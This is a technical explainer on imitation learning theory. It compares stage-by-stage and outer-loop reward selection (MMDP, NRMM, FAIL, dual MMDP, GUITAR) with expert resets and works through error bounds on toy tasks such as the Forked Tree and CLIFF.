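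Removing −r may not be enough. If F also contains the middle-row reward from the first section, going up has a shortfall of 6.4 under that reward, and MMDP goes straight again. The paper's result for DANTE needs a class in which no reward gives what the expert did a higher value than the safer alternative. A designer can sometimes justify such a class, for example if they know that nobody wants to be in the bottom row. The ε̄T² bound would still hold, because its proof requires only that r is in F.

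The performance difference lemma shows how going up compensates for the later slip. For the policy that goes up first, J_0 = 10, J_1 = 8.2 and J_2 = 10, so the terms for steps 1 and 2 are −1.8 and +1.8, which cancel. If F consists of r and −r, the stage games replace −1.8 with +1.8 because −r is the worst reward at step 1. The bound becomes 3.6 although the true gap is zero. If the same reward were applied to both steps, the terms would still cancel. Choosing a reward separately at each stage is therefore more pessimistic than choosing one for the whole episode.

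Even with a class closed under negation, MMDP has an advantage over cloning when the learner cannot copy the expert exactly. Suppose going straight is impossible at step 1 and the learner must go up or down. Cloning that only counts mismatched actions would treat the two as equally wrong. An MMDP learner would go up, because the worst-case shortfall is 1.8 for up and 8.2 for down. If the learner could also randomise, it could go up with probability 0.82 and down otherwise. This mixture earns 8.2 on average, so it has no shortfall under either r or −r. The learner would then choose it over always going up, even though always going up earns more.

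### One policy for all time steps

MMDP trains a separate policy for every time step, which is a burden in long episodes. Swamy and colleagues did not implement it because their experimental tasks could last 1,000 steps. Their second algorithm, No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM), learns a single policy for all steps.

NRMM builds on No-Regret Policy Iteration (NRPI). *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes NRPI as a kind of generalisation of PSDP. NRPI assumes a known reward or cost. In each round it picks a random time step, samples a state from the baseline distribution for that step, takes an exploratory action and follows the current policy to the end. This gives an estimate of how good the action is when followed by the current policy. A no-regret rule then updates the policy, for example by training a classifier on the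 estimates from all rounds so far. Ross and Bagnell suggest that using the earlier data prevents the oscillations that can occur when each new policy responds only to the last one.

They also describe the imitation method AggreVaTe, in which the learner acts first and the expert finishes the episode. This can mislead a learner that is less skilled than the expert. In their example, a driver can take a short, narrow road between cliffs or a longer, safe road. The expert handles the narrow road well, so that road looks better in the estimates, but the learner eventually falls off. In NRPI, the learner finishes the episode itself, so the estimates for the narrow road include the learner's own falls. The learner may still drive the long road badly if the baseline distribution contains no states from that road.

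For any policy π′ in the class, the expected cost of NRPI's uniform mixture is at most

J(π′) + T · (average regret) + T · Q_max · D,

where J now measures cost, Q_max is the largest possible future cost and D is the distance between the baseline distribution and the states π′ visits. Q_max can be as large as T, so even a modest distance can make the bound useless. Ross and Bagnell acknowledge this limitation. In imitation under realizability, one can take π′ to be the expert and sample from the expert's states, which makes D zero.

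NRMM adds the choice of reward. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick a random time step and an expert state from that step. Take a random action and follow the current policy π_i to the end. Repeat this many times.
2. Let π_i play whole episodes from the beginning. Choose the reward f_i under which π_i falls furthest short of the expert.
3. Score each action from step 1 by the total of f_i from that action to the end of the episode. Add these scores to the data from earlier rounds, which keep the scores their own rewards gave them.
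4. Find a policy that chooses high-scoring actions across all the data, with an entropy bonus. This is π_{i+1}.

At the end, the algorithm returns the policy with the lowest validation error. This algorithm is the primal version of NRMM. Swamy and colleagues also describe a variant that chooses the reward by a no-regret rule, using all the policies so far.

Step 2 requires extra episodes. The learner could choose the reward from the partial episodes in step 1 instead, but Swamy and colleagues show that whole episodes give less noisy comparisons. If an episode has T steps and the rewards at different steps are independent with variance σ², the comparison has variance T(T − 1)σ² with partial episodes and 2Tσ² with whole episodes compared step by step. For 100 steps, the variance is 9,900σ² with partial episodes and 200σ² with whole ones.

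The guarantee has the same form as MMDP's. Let S_i(π) be the expected score in round i when π chooses one action in an expert state and π_i plays the rest. The performance difference lemma, applied to π_i, gives

J(π_E, f_i) − J(π_i, f_i) = T · [S_i(π_E) − S_i(π_i)].

The no-regret rule ensures that the average of S_i(π_i) approaches the average score of the best fixed policy. The expert's policy is one of the candidates, so the average shortfall is at most T times the average regret. This bound equals ε̄T², where ε̄ is the average regret divided by T to put it on the same scale as before. Since f_i is the worst reward for π_i, the shortfall under the true reward is no larger. At least one of the policies does as well as the average, so the bound holds for that policy too.

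Here ε̄ is an average over rounds. It shrinks as training continues, for many problems in proportion to 1/√N after N rounds. MMDP always ends after T stages, but the number of rounds NRMM needs depends on the problem.

NRMM revises the reward after each update of a policy that covers all time steps. It is not strictly a stage-by-stage method, because it never finishes one time step before moving to another. Like GAIL, it is also not a clean outer-loop method. Swamy and colleagues describe NRMM as GAIL with expert resets.

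### Solving the stages forwards

An earlier algorithm, Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning (FAIL), also solves one small game per time step, but starts from the first step. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) presents it, using the example of a robot that learns a task by watching an expert. The demonstrations contain the states but not the expert's actions, and the learner can start episodes only at the beginning.

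To reach step t, FAIL runs the policies it has already fixed for the earlier steps. It takes a random action, records the next state, and looks for a policy π_t that makes the distribution of next states resemble the expert's at step t + 1. An opposing player chooses a function f of the next state whose average differs most between the two distributions. FAIL solves this game by a primal method, using Follow the Regularized Leader for the policy, and keeps the policy with the smallest measured difference.

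MMDP treats f as a reward and adds it up over the rest of the episode, while FAIL applies f to one state. A suitable f for FAIL therefore has to summarise the future by itself. The most important candidate is the expert's value function V*, the expected future cost if the expert takes over in a given state. Reversing the argument behind the lemma, so that the learner acts first and the expert finishes the episode, shows why. The average of V* over the states the learner reaches then reflects the cost of its first t steps.

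The theory makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many actions.
- The only cost comes at the last step, depends on the final state and is at most 1.
- The policy class for each step contains the expert's policy for that step.
- The class of functions for each step contains the expert's value function and is closed under negation.
- Both classes are finite. Sun and colleagues explain that standard methods extend the result to infinite classes of limited complexity.

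With T for the horizon, the guarantee is that with high probability

J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ T²ε_B + T²ε,

where J is again a cost. The learner can reduce ε by collecting more data. Since the total cost is at most 1, the bound is informative for a 50-step task only if ε_B + ε is below 0.0004.

The term ε_B, the average inherent Bellman error, measures a limitation of the function classes. FAIL needs it because copying the expert does not guarantee a good match at every stage. The learner may already be in states the expert would not be in, and the expert's action there may lead somewhere new. Suppose the functions for one step cannot distinguish the middle row of the corridor from the bottom row, but the functions for the next step can. A slip would then go undetected at the first step and count as an error at the next. To avoid this, for every function g in the class for step t + 1, the class for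 step t should contain a function close to the expected value of g after the expert's action from each state. ε_B is the gap between that expected value and the closest function in the class for step t, averaged over states that the learner and the expert visit, for the g that makes this gap largest.

A richer class of functions can reduce ε_B but requires more data. Sun and colleagues show that when the class contains every bounded function and the number of possible observations is enormous, two samples from the same policy have almost no observations in common. The opposing player can then tell the samples apart perfectly without learning which policy is better. In some settings a restricted class has no Bellman error, for example when the expert's actions and the environment's responses change smoothly with the state. An expert who will take over for one step on request also removes ε_B,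 and the bound becomes Tε.

The order of the stages determines which mistakes each algorithm can take into account. Suppose the slip at step 2 of the corridor is unavoidable but the learner can still choose what to do afterwards. When FAIL trains its policy for step 3, a fifth of its training episodes are in the bottom row. The policy learns to go back up to match the expert's next states, so it loses only one step of reward and earns 9.8 on average. MMDP trains its policy for step 3 on the expert's states, which are all in the middle row. Its behaviour in the bottom row depends on how it generalises, and if it goes straight everywhere, the return is 8.2. If the slip led off a cliff, FAIL could not account for it when training the policy for step 1, because it would not yet have trained the policy that slips.

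Sun and colleagues compared FAIL with a states-only version of GAIL on three simulated control tasks. FAIL did better on Reacher, a 50-step arm movement task, and much better on two tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the target. On the 100-step Swimmer task, GAIL did better in some configurations. They attribute GAIL's advantage on Swimmer to FAIL learning a separate policy for each step, which takes more data as the horizon grows.

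The two directions can also be combined. Song, Bagnell and Singh (2024), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone*, study a setting with a known reward, a collection of recorded states and no ability to reset to them. They first use FAIL to learn a policy that visits states with about the same frequencies as the recordings. Running this policy up to step t replaces a reset, so PSDP can then train the final policy backwards. The method requires that some policy in the class, or a mixture of such policies, could have produced the recorded states. Song and colleagues give evidence that if this assumption fails, learning without resets can take exponentially more data.

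## Can outer-loop selection fail when policy search starts from the expert's states?

In the first version of their paper, dated 26 March 2023, Swamy and colleagues wrote that running PSDP to completion under one reward before revising the reward "can provably fail". In version 4, dated 29 January 2024, they call that claim incorrect.

Outer-loop selection might fail here because the basic dual proof uses a best response in every round, which a search that starts from the expert's states cannot guarantee. The search starts only from states the expert visits, so it can miss a better route through states the expert never visits. With the expert's states as its baseline, PSDP guarantees only that the new policy does about as well as the expert under the current reward. Outer-loop selection works with expert resets only if the dual proof still holds under this weaker guarantee.

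Theorem 3.9, the formal result in the first version, describes a task where a dual form of NRMM never matches the expert. This method updates one policy for all time steps and does not run PSDP, so the proof did not cover the claim about PSDP.

The conference version came out between these two texts, in the 2023 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). David Wu is listed as an author on it and on versions 2 and 3, but not on versions 1 and 4. The conference abstract reports an exponential speed-up from using the expert's states and does not mention when the reward changes. Neither the author list nor the abstract shows which answer the conference text gives, so version 4 is safer to cite on this question.

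The withdrawal does not affect the case for expert resets themselves. Swamy's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026), still has a chapter on imitation without global exploration, including a long section on expert resets.

### The Forked Tree

The task behind Theorem 3.9, the Forked Tree, has two steps and three actions: left, centre and right. There are two candidate rewards, the true reward r and a distractor r̃. The total reward depends on the path:

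| Path | Return under r | Return under r̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then any action | 2 | 3 |
| Centre, then right | 0 | 4 |
| Right, then centre | 0 | 4 |
| Any other path | 0 | 0 |

The expert goes left. No path earns more under r, but two paths earn more under the distractor r̃, so the expert is not optimal for r̃.

Suppose the learner can choose among three policies, each repeating one action at both steps. "Always left" matches the expert. "Always centre" and "always right" earn nothing under either reward, because the paths worth 4 require a change of action. A learner that compared the returns of the three policies would choose "always left" under both rewards. Randomising would not help either, because a policy that picks centre or right with equal probability at each step takes one of the paths worth 4 only half the time. It therefore earns 2 on average under r̃, less than the 3 that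 "always left" earns.

The dual method in the theorem starts in an expert state, tries an action and lets the previous policy finish the episode, rather than comparing whole episodes in this way. The new policy is the one whose actions score best in these trials. Half the trials start at step 1 and half at step 2. At step 2 the expert has already gone left, so all three actions are equally good and the trials do not distinguish the policies. Only the step 1 trials do, and they count for half, so the score of an action is half the return of taking it first and then following the previous policy.

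Suppose the learner begins with "always right" and the current reward is r̃. The scores are then as follows:

| Previous policy | Score of left | Score of centre | Score of right | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | Always centre |
| Always centre | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | Always right |

The second update brings the learner back to where it began, and the two updates repeat forever. (One entry in the tables of the first version seems to read 2 where these payoffs give 1.5. The result is the same.)

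The reward player does not break the cycle. Both of the learner's policies fall short of the expert by 3 under the distractor r̃ and by 2 under the true reward r, so the reward player keeps choosing r̃. Returning a mixture of the two policies does not help, because both earn nothing and so does any mixture of them. The gap under the true reward stays at 2 however long the method runs.

This counterexample is valid, but it only shows that the method can fail, because the same method can succeed on the same tree with a different initial reward. If the reward player begins halfway between r and r̃, going left earns 2.5 and the paths that were worth 4 earn 2. When the previous policy is "always right", left scores 1.25 and centre scores 1, so the learner finds the expert's policy in its first update.

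### Why the greedy update goes in circles

The trials measured the value of going to the centre once and then following the old policy. Centre scored 2 because the old policy went right next. The learner then adopts "always centre", which replaces the old policy and so never goes right.

By the performance difference lemma, as in the guarantee for NRMM, a policy's shortfall equals T times the difference between the expert's average score and the policy's own, provided that the same policy finishes the episodes. For "always centre" under r̃, the expert's action scores 1.5 and the policy's own action scores 0. With T = 2, this gives the correct gap of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The greedy update's error is that it maximises the score when the old policy finishes the episode. A high score then shows that the old policy could improve by changing one action, but it does not limit how far the new policy falls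 behind the expert when playing the whole episode itself.

PSDP avoids the problem because it freezes the policy for step 2 before it runs the trials for step 1. After training, the learner therefore takes the same path that earned a high score in the trials.

NRPI has a single policy for all steps, so it cannot freeze the later part first. It relies on a no-regret rule that uses the scores from all earlier updates. On the Forked Tree, the totals after two updates are:

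| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with "always right" finishing | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Scores with "always centre" finishing | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 |

After the first row, the learner switches to "always centre", as before. After the second row, left has the highest total, so the learner adopts the expert's policy. From then on, "always left" finishes the episodes. Left scores 1.5 and the other actions score 0, so left's lead keeps growing.

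The running totals are enough in this example. In general, a rule that follows the current leader can itself oscillate, so NRPI needs a no-regret rule, such as Follow the Regularized Leader.

Regret also measures the failure of the greedy update. When each of the greedy learner's policies finishes its own episodes, the action that policy chooses scores 0, while left always scores 1.5. The learner's regret grows by 1.5 per update, so its average regret never falls. Multiplying 1.5 by T = 2 recovers the constant gap of 3 under r̃.

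The reward stayed at r̃ throughout this repair, and the learner escaped the cycle because it kept its earlier scores. Theorem 3.9 thus identifies a flaw in a particular kind of policy update, but it does not show that a reward must change at every stage.

### A response that competes with the expert

An expert-competitive response to f_i only has to satisfy

J(π_E, f_i) − J(π_i, f_i) ≤ a small error.

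An expert-competitive policy, or "relative best response", may fall well short of the optimum as long as it does not fall far short of the expert. If the expert's policy is in the policy class, every best response is also expert-competitive, but an expert-competitive policy need not be a best response. On the Forked Tree, for example, always going left is expert-competitive under r̃, but a learner that can choose a different action at each step could earn 4.

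Ren and colleagues illustrate the difference with a binary tree in which the expert always takes the leftmost path. The reward player can move a bonus among the three leaves the expert does not visit. If the learner must find the best response, it may have to search the whole tree again each time the bonus moves, and its policy can change completely from round to round. It can stay on the leftmost path, wherever the bonus is, if it only has to do as well as the expert.

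Two outer-loop methods use this weaker kind of response. Dual MMDP runs PSDP through all T stages under a fixed reward. Dual NRMM, in its corrected form, runs enough NRPI updates under a fixed reward. Both methods then revise the reward with a no-regret rule and repeat.

To state their guarantee, let N be the number of outer rounds and let π̄ be the uniform mixture of the N policies. Let δ̄ be the reward player's average regret, with its losses divided by T so that the scale does not depend on the length of the episode. Let ε be the error of the policy search at each stage, on the same per-step scale as before. Under realizability,

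J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ δ̄T + εT².

The basic dual proof already shows that the gap on the left is at most

(1/N) Σ g_i(f_i) + δ̄T,

where g_i(f_i) is the learner's shortfall in round i under that round's reward. In the basic proof, each g_i(f_i) is at most zero because π_i is optimal for f_i. Here it is enough to show that each g_i(f_i) is at most εT².

For dual MMDP, the performance difference lemma supplies the missing bound. With Q_t defined as for MMDP, the lemma gives

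g_i(f_i) = Σ E[Q_t(s, a_E; f_i) − Q_t(s, a; f_i)],

summed over the T steps, with s drawn from the expert's states at step t. At each stage, PSDP looks for the policy whose actions have the highest average Q_t in exactly those states. The expert's policy is one of the candidates. If the search comes within Tε of the best candidate, the expert's action can be better by at most Tε on average. Adding up T such terms gives εT², which completes the proof.

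The argument doesn't depend on whether another policy could earn more than π_i under f_i, so the expert's states are sufficient for the search even if the optimal policy for f_i visits entirely different states.

For dual NRMM, the earlier argument for NRMM applies to the K updates the search makes under f_i. It bounds the average shortfall of the K policies by εT², where ε is the average regret of the updates divided by T. The search can return the uniform mixture of these policies. It can also return the best one, because the learner knows f_i and can measure each policy's return under it. The learner cannot select among the outer rounds this way, because the reward that matters there is unknown.

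On the Forked Tree, with r̃ as the reward and "always right" as the starting policy, the sequence is "always right", "always centre" and then "always left" from the third policy onwards. The first two each fall 3 short of the expert under r̃, so a mixture of K policies has a shortfall of 6/K for K ≥ 2. The mixture needs more than 60 policies to get its shortfall below 0.1, while choosing the best policy needs only three. That policy, "always left", matches the expert under both rewards.

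More outer rounds reduce the δ̄ term in the bound, while more practice inside each round reduces the ε term. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, δ̄ is 0.01 and ε is 0.0001. Each term is then 1, so the bound is 2. If δ̄ falls in proportion to 1/√N, four times as many rounds would reduce the bound to 1.5. Further rounds could not bring it below 1 without a better policy search.

### Competing on average

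The proof uses only the sum of the shortfalls g_i(f_i), so the policy search does not have to succeed in every round. Ren and colleagues build their theorem on this observation. They define an expert-relative regret oracle as a policy-selection method whose total shortfall from the expert, over any sequence of N rewards, is at most some quantity Reg_π(N). If Reg_f(N) is the reward player's regret with losses divided by T, their bound on the mixture's gap is

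Reg_π(N)/N + T · Reg_f(N)/N.

This is the earlier bound with the average policy error in place of εT². A search that falls 0.3 short of the expert in one round and beats the expert by 0.1 in each of the next three has an average shortfall of zero, so it meets a condition on the average but not one that each round must satisfy separately. Ren and colleagues point out that the 2023 proofs require the stricter, per-round condition. This matters for their own model-based methods, which are guaranteed to compete with the expert only on average.

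Ren and colleagues also name PSDP and NRPI as algorithms that satisfy the oracle's condition, and note that the proofs for MMDP and NRMM use essentially the same property. Methods that choose their rewards at different times therefore share this property. A method can get it from expert resets or, as they also show, from training on a mixture of the expert's data and the learner's own.

The two versions of the argument differ in whether the policy player sees the current reward before choosing a policy. In the proof for dual MMDP, the player sees f_i before choosing π_i. In Ren and colleagues' definition, π_i depends only on the rewards up to f_{i−1}, so the player has to choose a policy that does well under f_i without knowing f_i. A learner that simply ran PSDP on f_{i−1} would be optimizing the previous round's reward instead of the current one.

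The loss from that delay is at most 2T times the largest change, between two rounds, in the reward for any state and action. One factor of T comes from the change in the expert's return and the other from the change in the learner's. The loss is small if the reward player changes the reward slowly, for example by using Follow the Regularized Leader with a strong penalty. It could be large if the reward player switches from one reward to its opposite.

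### Dual MMDP on the Forked Tree

Dual MMDP trains a separate policy for each time step, so it can take the paths worth 4. Suppose the first reward is r̃. PSDP starts at step 2, in the state the expert reaches by going left. All three actions are equally good there, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Assume that the learner also uses the chosen action in the other states at step 2, where it has had no practice. PSDP then freezes this action and chooses the first one:

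| Frozen second action | Left first | Centre first | Right first | Resulting policy | Its return under r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 0 | 0 | Left, then left | 2 |
| Centre | 3 | 0 | 4 | Right, then centre | 0 |
| Right | 3 | 4 | 0 | Centre, then right | 0 |

The three middle columns show returns under r̃. In every row, the resulting policy's return is at least as high as the expert's, which is 3. In the first row it is below the optimum of 4, so PSDP has not found a best response. But that is the only row in which the learner matches the expert under the true reward straight away.

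The other two rows look worse. If the learner freezes "right", its first policy goes centre and then right. This policy scores 1 more than the expert under r̃ but 2 less under r. Someone who stopped the method here might conclude that outer-loop selection had failed, since the learner scores well on the wrong reward.

The total shortfall is now 2 under r and −1 under r̃, so a reward player that picks the reward with the larger total switches to r. Under r, going left earns 2 and everything else earns 0, and PSDP goes left. The shortfall in this round is zero under both rewards, so the totals do not change, the reward player stays with r, and the learner keeps going left.

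After N rounds, the mixture contains one policy that falls 2 short of the expert under r and N − 1 policies that match the expert. The mixture's gap under r is 2/N, which is 0.2 after ten rounds and 0.02 after a hundred.

These numbers let us check the terms of the proof. Over the whole run, the learner's shortfalls under the rewards the reward player chose sum to −1, all from the first round. The best single reward in hindsight is r, with a total shortfall of 2. The reward player's regret is the difference, 2 − (−1) = 3. Dividing the learner's sum and the regret by N and adding them gives −1/N + 3/N = 2/N, which is the gap of the mixture.

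The first response does no lasting damage because the reward player can use it as evidence. A policy that exploits the distractor has a shortfall under r, so the total favours r from then on. This requires the true reward, r, to be in F. If F contained only r̃, the learner could go centre and then right forever, because it would have no shortfall under r̃ despite a gap of 2 under r.

Holding one reward for a whole episode can even be an advantage. In the corridor, when F consists of r and −r, MMDP loses 1.8 because it can use −r at step 1 and r at step 2, whereas Dual MMDP must use the same reward at both steps. If Dual MMDP starts with r, the learner goes up first and earns 10, matching the expert's return in one round. Under −r both earn −10, so neither reward in F separates them.

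If the reward player starts with −r, the first policy heads for the bottom row and falls 10 short of the expert under r. The reward player then switches to r, and the learner moves up first in every later round, so the average gap over N rounds is 10/N. With the same class, stage-by-stage selection stays 1.8 short of the expert.

This advantage depends on the reward class, just as MMDP's success in the corridor did. If F also contains the reward for the middle row, the policy of going up first falls 8.2 short under that reward, so outer-loop selection can no longer choose that policy.

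### How an outer-loop method can still go wrong

The bound for dual methods requires a policy search that competes with the expert, a no-regret rule for the reward, and a mixture of the resulting policies. If any one of these is missing, the failure can recur.

The greedy learner in Theorem 3.9 fails because its inner search stops too early. In each round, it makes one update, discards its scores and starts again from the new policy. Every round leaves a shortfall of 3 under r̃. Switching to r would end the cycle, because the action left would then score 1 and the other actions would score 0. But the reward player never switches, because r̃ gives the larger shortfall in every round.

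Stopping PSDP halfway can do the same, because it works backwards and trains the early steps last. On the Forked Tree, a search that stopped after training step 2 would leave the first action random or as it was before. If the first action and the frozen second action are both centre, the learner earns nothing.

Occasional failures are less serious. The largest possible shortfall in this task is 3, so if the search fails completely in one round out of a hundred and competes with the expert in the rest, the failures add at most 0.03 to the average shortfall. This calculation does not cover a search that makes only partial progress in every round, which needs a separate argument.

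The reward player's rule matters just as much. Suppose dual MMDP completes every policy search, but the reward player responds only to the latest policy. The reward player starts with r̃, and the learner goes centre and then right. The worst reward for this policy is r, so the reward player switches to r and the learner goes left. The learner now has no shortfall under either reward, so the two rewards tie. If the reward player breaks the tie in favour of r̃, the learner goes centre and then right again, and the two policies alternate.

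Half the policies in this run fall 2 short of the expert under r, so the mixture's gap stays at 1, even though each policy did at least as well as the expert under the reward it was trained on. The method fails because the reward player does not take into account that the same policy fell short under r two rounds earlier. With a running total of the gaps, r would have stayed ahead, at 2 against −1.

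Even when both players follow suitable rules, a single policy from the run may be a poor choice. The Forked Tree shows this if the reward player can blend the two rewards. Let λ be the weight on r and 1 − λ the weight on r̃. Going left earns 3 − λ, while centre-then-right earns 4(1 − λ). Assume that the frozen second action is always to go right and that the learner breaks ties by going left. The learner goes left if λ is at least 1/3, and otherwise goes centre and then right.

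Each round of centre-then-right adds 2 to the total shortfall under r and takes 1 from the total under r̃, so the lead of r grows by 3. Rounds in which the learner goes left change nothing. Suppose the reward player uses Follow the Regularized Leader with the penalty λ²/(2η), which sets λ to η times the lead of r, up to a maximum of 1. When the number of rounds is not known in advance, a common choice is to shrink η in proportion to one over the square root of the round number. With η = 1/(9√i) in round i, and k earlier rounds of centre-then-right, the weight is

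λ = 3k / (9√i) = k / (3√i).

This is below 1/3 whenever k is less than √i. The learner therefore goes centre and then right in rounds 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, each one more than a perfect square. As the penalty grows, λ moves back towards r̃ until the learner chooses the distractor again, and that bad round moves λ away from r̃.

The mixture still converges. It contains 10 bad policies after 100 rounds, with a gap of 0.2, and 100 bad policies after 10,000 rounds, with a gap of 0.02. But round 10,001 produces another bad policy. Someone who stopped there and kept only the latest policy would earn nothing under the true reward, while the mixture would be almost as good as the expert.

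Here the learner could avoid the bad policies by checking each policy against both rewards, since going left has no shortfall under either. This works only if the run contains a good policy, and the run in the earlier half-and-half task with two actions contained none.

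## What must hold for each approach to match the expert, and how do errors grow?

Outer-loop and stage-by-stage selection can both match the expert's return, but under different conditions. In the table, conventional outer-loop selection means the basic dual method, which searches from the true start of the episode, and stage-by-stage selection means MMDP. As before, δ̄ is the reward player's average regret. ε_start is how far the policy search falls short of the expert per step under the current reward, measured over whole episodes. ε and ε̄ are the search errors in the expert's states, as in the earlier bounds for dual MMDP and MMDP.

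| | Conventional outer-loop | Outer-loop with expert resets | Stage-by-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizability | Expert's policy in Π, true reward in F | Same | Same |
| Resets | Only to the start of an episode | To any demonstrated state | To any demonstrated state |
| Coverage of expert states | Enough to estimate the expert's return under each reward | Enough for that and for practice at every time step | Enough for practice at every time step |
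| Inner solution | Near-optimal policy for each reward | Policy that competes with the expert under each reward | Small worst-case shortfall at each stage |
| Output | Mixture of policies, one per round | Mixture of policies, one per round | One sequence of T policies |
| Bound on the loss | δ̄T + ε_start T | δ̄T + εT² | ε̄T² |

Conventional selection can use the simplest simulator but requires the hardest search. Swamy and colleagues note that many simulators allow expert resets, but that it is unclear how to do them in the real world. Resets also make the method depend more on the demonstrations, because a learner that practises only in demonstrated states gets no practice in any others.

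### Why the horizon can count twice

A learner that plays whole episodes from the true start experiences all the consequences of its mistakes. If it falls short of the expert by ε_start per step, it falls short by ε_start T over an episode of T steps.

Search from the expert's states tests one decision at a time. A mistake at step 1 affects only the practice runs that begin at step 1, because runs that begin at later steps start from the expert's states. Only one run in T begins at step 1, so the average error can be small even if the mistake ruins the whole episode.

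Swamy and colleagues use a task called CLIFF to prove that this can happen. In the first state, one action leads along a safe path and the other drops the agent off a cliff, where it loses 1 per step until the episode ends. The expert always takes the safe action. Suppose T = 100 and ε = 0.001, and the learner copies the expert except that it takes the wrong action in the first state with probability εT = 0.1. It has a 10% chance of losing 1 on each of 100 steps, so its expected loss is 10.

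Under MMDP, the measured error would be 0.1 at the first stage and zero at the other 99, an average of 0.001. The bound ε̄T² is 0.001 × 100² = 10, exactly the learner's loss. Over whole episodes from the true start, the same policy loses 10/100 = 0.1 per step, so the linear bound is also 0.1 × 100 = 10. But a training error of 0.001 guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 if the error is measured from the true start, whereas the loss can be 10 if the error is measured in the expert's states.

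The T² growth also assumes that the average error stays the same as episodes get longer. If T doubles to 200 and ε stays at 0.001, the chance of a slip rises to 0.2 and the expected loss to 40. If the chance of a slip instead stays at 0.1, the average error halves and the expected loss only doubles, to 20.

CLIFF is a worst case because the agent cannot climb back. If one step were enough to return to the path, the penalty for a slip would be about 1 instead of 100. But the learner would have to know how to climb back, and it gets no practice when it searches from the expert's states, because the expert never falls.

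One remedy is to start some practice runs from expert states and others from the true start. Swamy and colleagues do this in FILTER, a variant of NRMM. Its loss is at most the smaller of ε̄T² and a linear bound based on the learner's worst-case shortfall over whole episodes. But they could not show that training on the mixture makes either error small.

### When no available policy matches the expert

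Realizability often fails in practice. *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* (Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that when it fails, and without further assumptions, no IRL algorithm can in the worst case learn a competitive policy from a number of interactions polynomial in the horizon.

The 2025 paper by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues uses a result by Jia and colleagues. For any C up to 2^T, there are tasks with two actions and a class of C policies, excluding the expert's, in which a learner needs on the order of C queries to get within 1/4 of the optimum. With T = 20, C can be about a million. The result holds even if the learner sees the true reward and can ask for the expert's expected future return after any action, which is much more than an IRL learner knows.

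Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that the demonstrations can still contain enough information, using an algorithm called STILE. It assumes that the learner knows which states and actions each policy would produce, and it picks the policy whose distribution of states and actions is hardest to tell apart from the demonstrations. Its loss grows linearly with the effective horizon and with the distance between the expert and the closest available policy, and there is an added sampling error. But STILE must compare every pair of policies, which means about 500 billion comparisons for a million policies.

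One condition proposed for a practical algorithm is called reward-agnostic policy completeness. It concerns how much a learner could gain by changing its action in a state the expert visits and then continuing with its current policy. For a given policy and reward, the completeness error is the gain from choosing the best action in each state minus the gain from following the best policy in the class Π, averaged over the expert's states. The largest such error over all policies in Π and rewards in F is ε_Π. Approximate policy completeness means that ε_Π stays bounded as T grows.

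This condition can hold when the expert's policy is outside the class. It can also fail when the expert's policy is inside, because the class may lack good improvements to its other policies.

Their algorithm, GUITAR, is an outer-loop method that runs PSDP under each reward. With unlimited demonstrations and N outer rounds, the loss of its mixture is at most

Tε_Π + T²ε + T√(ln|F| / N).

Only the first term comes from the limits of the policy class, and it is linear in T if ε_Π stays bounded. The second term comes from imperfect search from expert states. More search can reduce it, and an error of ε = 1/T makes it linear too. With T = 100, ε_Π = 0.05 and ε = 0.0001, the first two terms are 5 and 1, so more search could reduce their sum from 6 to 5 at best.

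Two versions of CLIFF show how ε_Π relates to the loss. Suppose F contains only the true reward and every available policy slips with probability 0.1 in the first state. A free choice of action there would gain 10, while no policy in the class gains anything. Averaging that gain over 100 states gives an ε_Π of 0.1, which is the same for any horizon, so the loss grows linearly. Now suppose every available policy slips with probability 0.001 at each step. The expected loss is about 4.9 for T = 100 and about 19 for T = 200. ε_Π nearly doubles, from 0.049 to 0.094, so the loss grows almost as fast as T² over this range. The condition still holds, because a free choice of action gains less than 1 in every expert state, which keeps ε_Π below 1 for any T. In much longer episodes the growth becomes linear, since the loss cannot exceed T.

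Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their condition does not capture whether any policy can recover from a mistake. The condition is also hard to check because it involves every policy and reward in the two classes.

A learner that cannot follow the expert's route may do better to practise from states off that route. If a robot is too wide for the expert's corridor, practising beyond the corridor does not help it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend adding states from other data, such as imperfect demonstrations by a similar robot, that cover the route of the best policy available to the learner. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between how often that policy visits a state and how often the state appears in the extra data. However, the proof in their appendix uses the expert's visits in this ratio, so it supports covering the expert's route but does not establish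 the benefit of covering the best available policy's route.

### Does cloning need T² demonstrations?

The usual argument against behavioural cloning resembles the CLIFF calculation. A cloned policy that errs at an average rate of ε in the expert's states can lose εT² in total over T steps. With n demonstrations, standard theory for a loss that counts wrong actions gives an ε of about ln|Π|/n. The total loss can then be as large as T² ln|Π|/n, so a task twice as long would need four times as many demonstrations to keep the same bound.

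Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is not true of cloning in general. They study maximum-likelihood cloning, which minimises the logarithmic loss, the sum of −log π(a|s) over every step of every demonstration. If the expert is deterministic and its policy is in the class, then with probability 1 − δ the cloned policy loses at most

8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

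where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, R is 1 and the length of the task does not appear in the bound. If every step can earn 1, R is T and the bound is linear, provided that the policy class does not grow with T.

The proof uses the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode. Until they first disagree, they are in the same states, so this chance is the same whether one follows the learner or the expert. An episode with a disagreement can lose at most R. In CLIFF the chance is 0.1 and R is 100, which again gives a loss of 10.

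CLIFF's lower bound is therefore still correct. Foster and colleagues show that the chance of any mistake in an episode falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The older analysis gave this rate only for the average error per step, which can be T times smaller.

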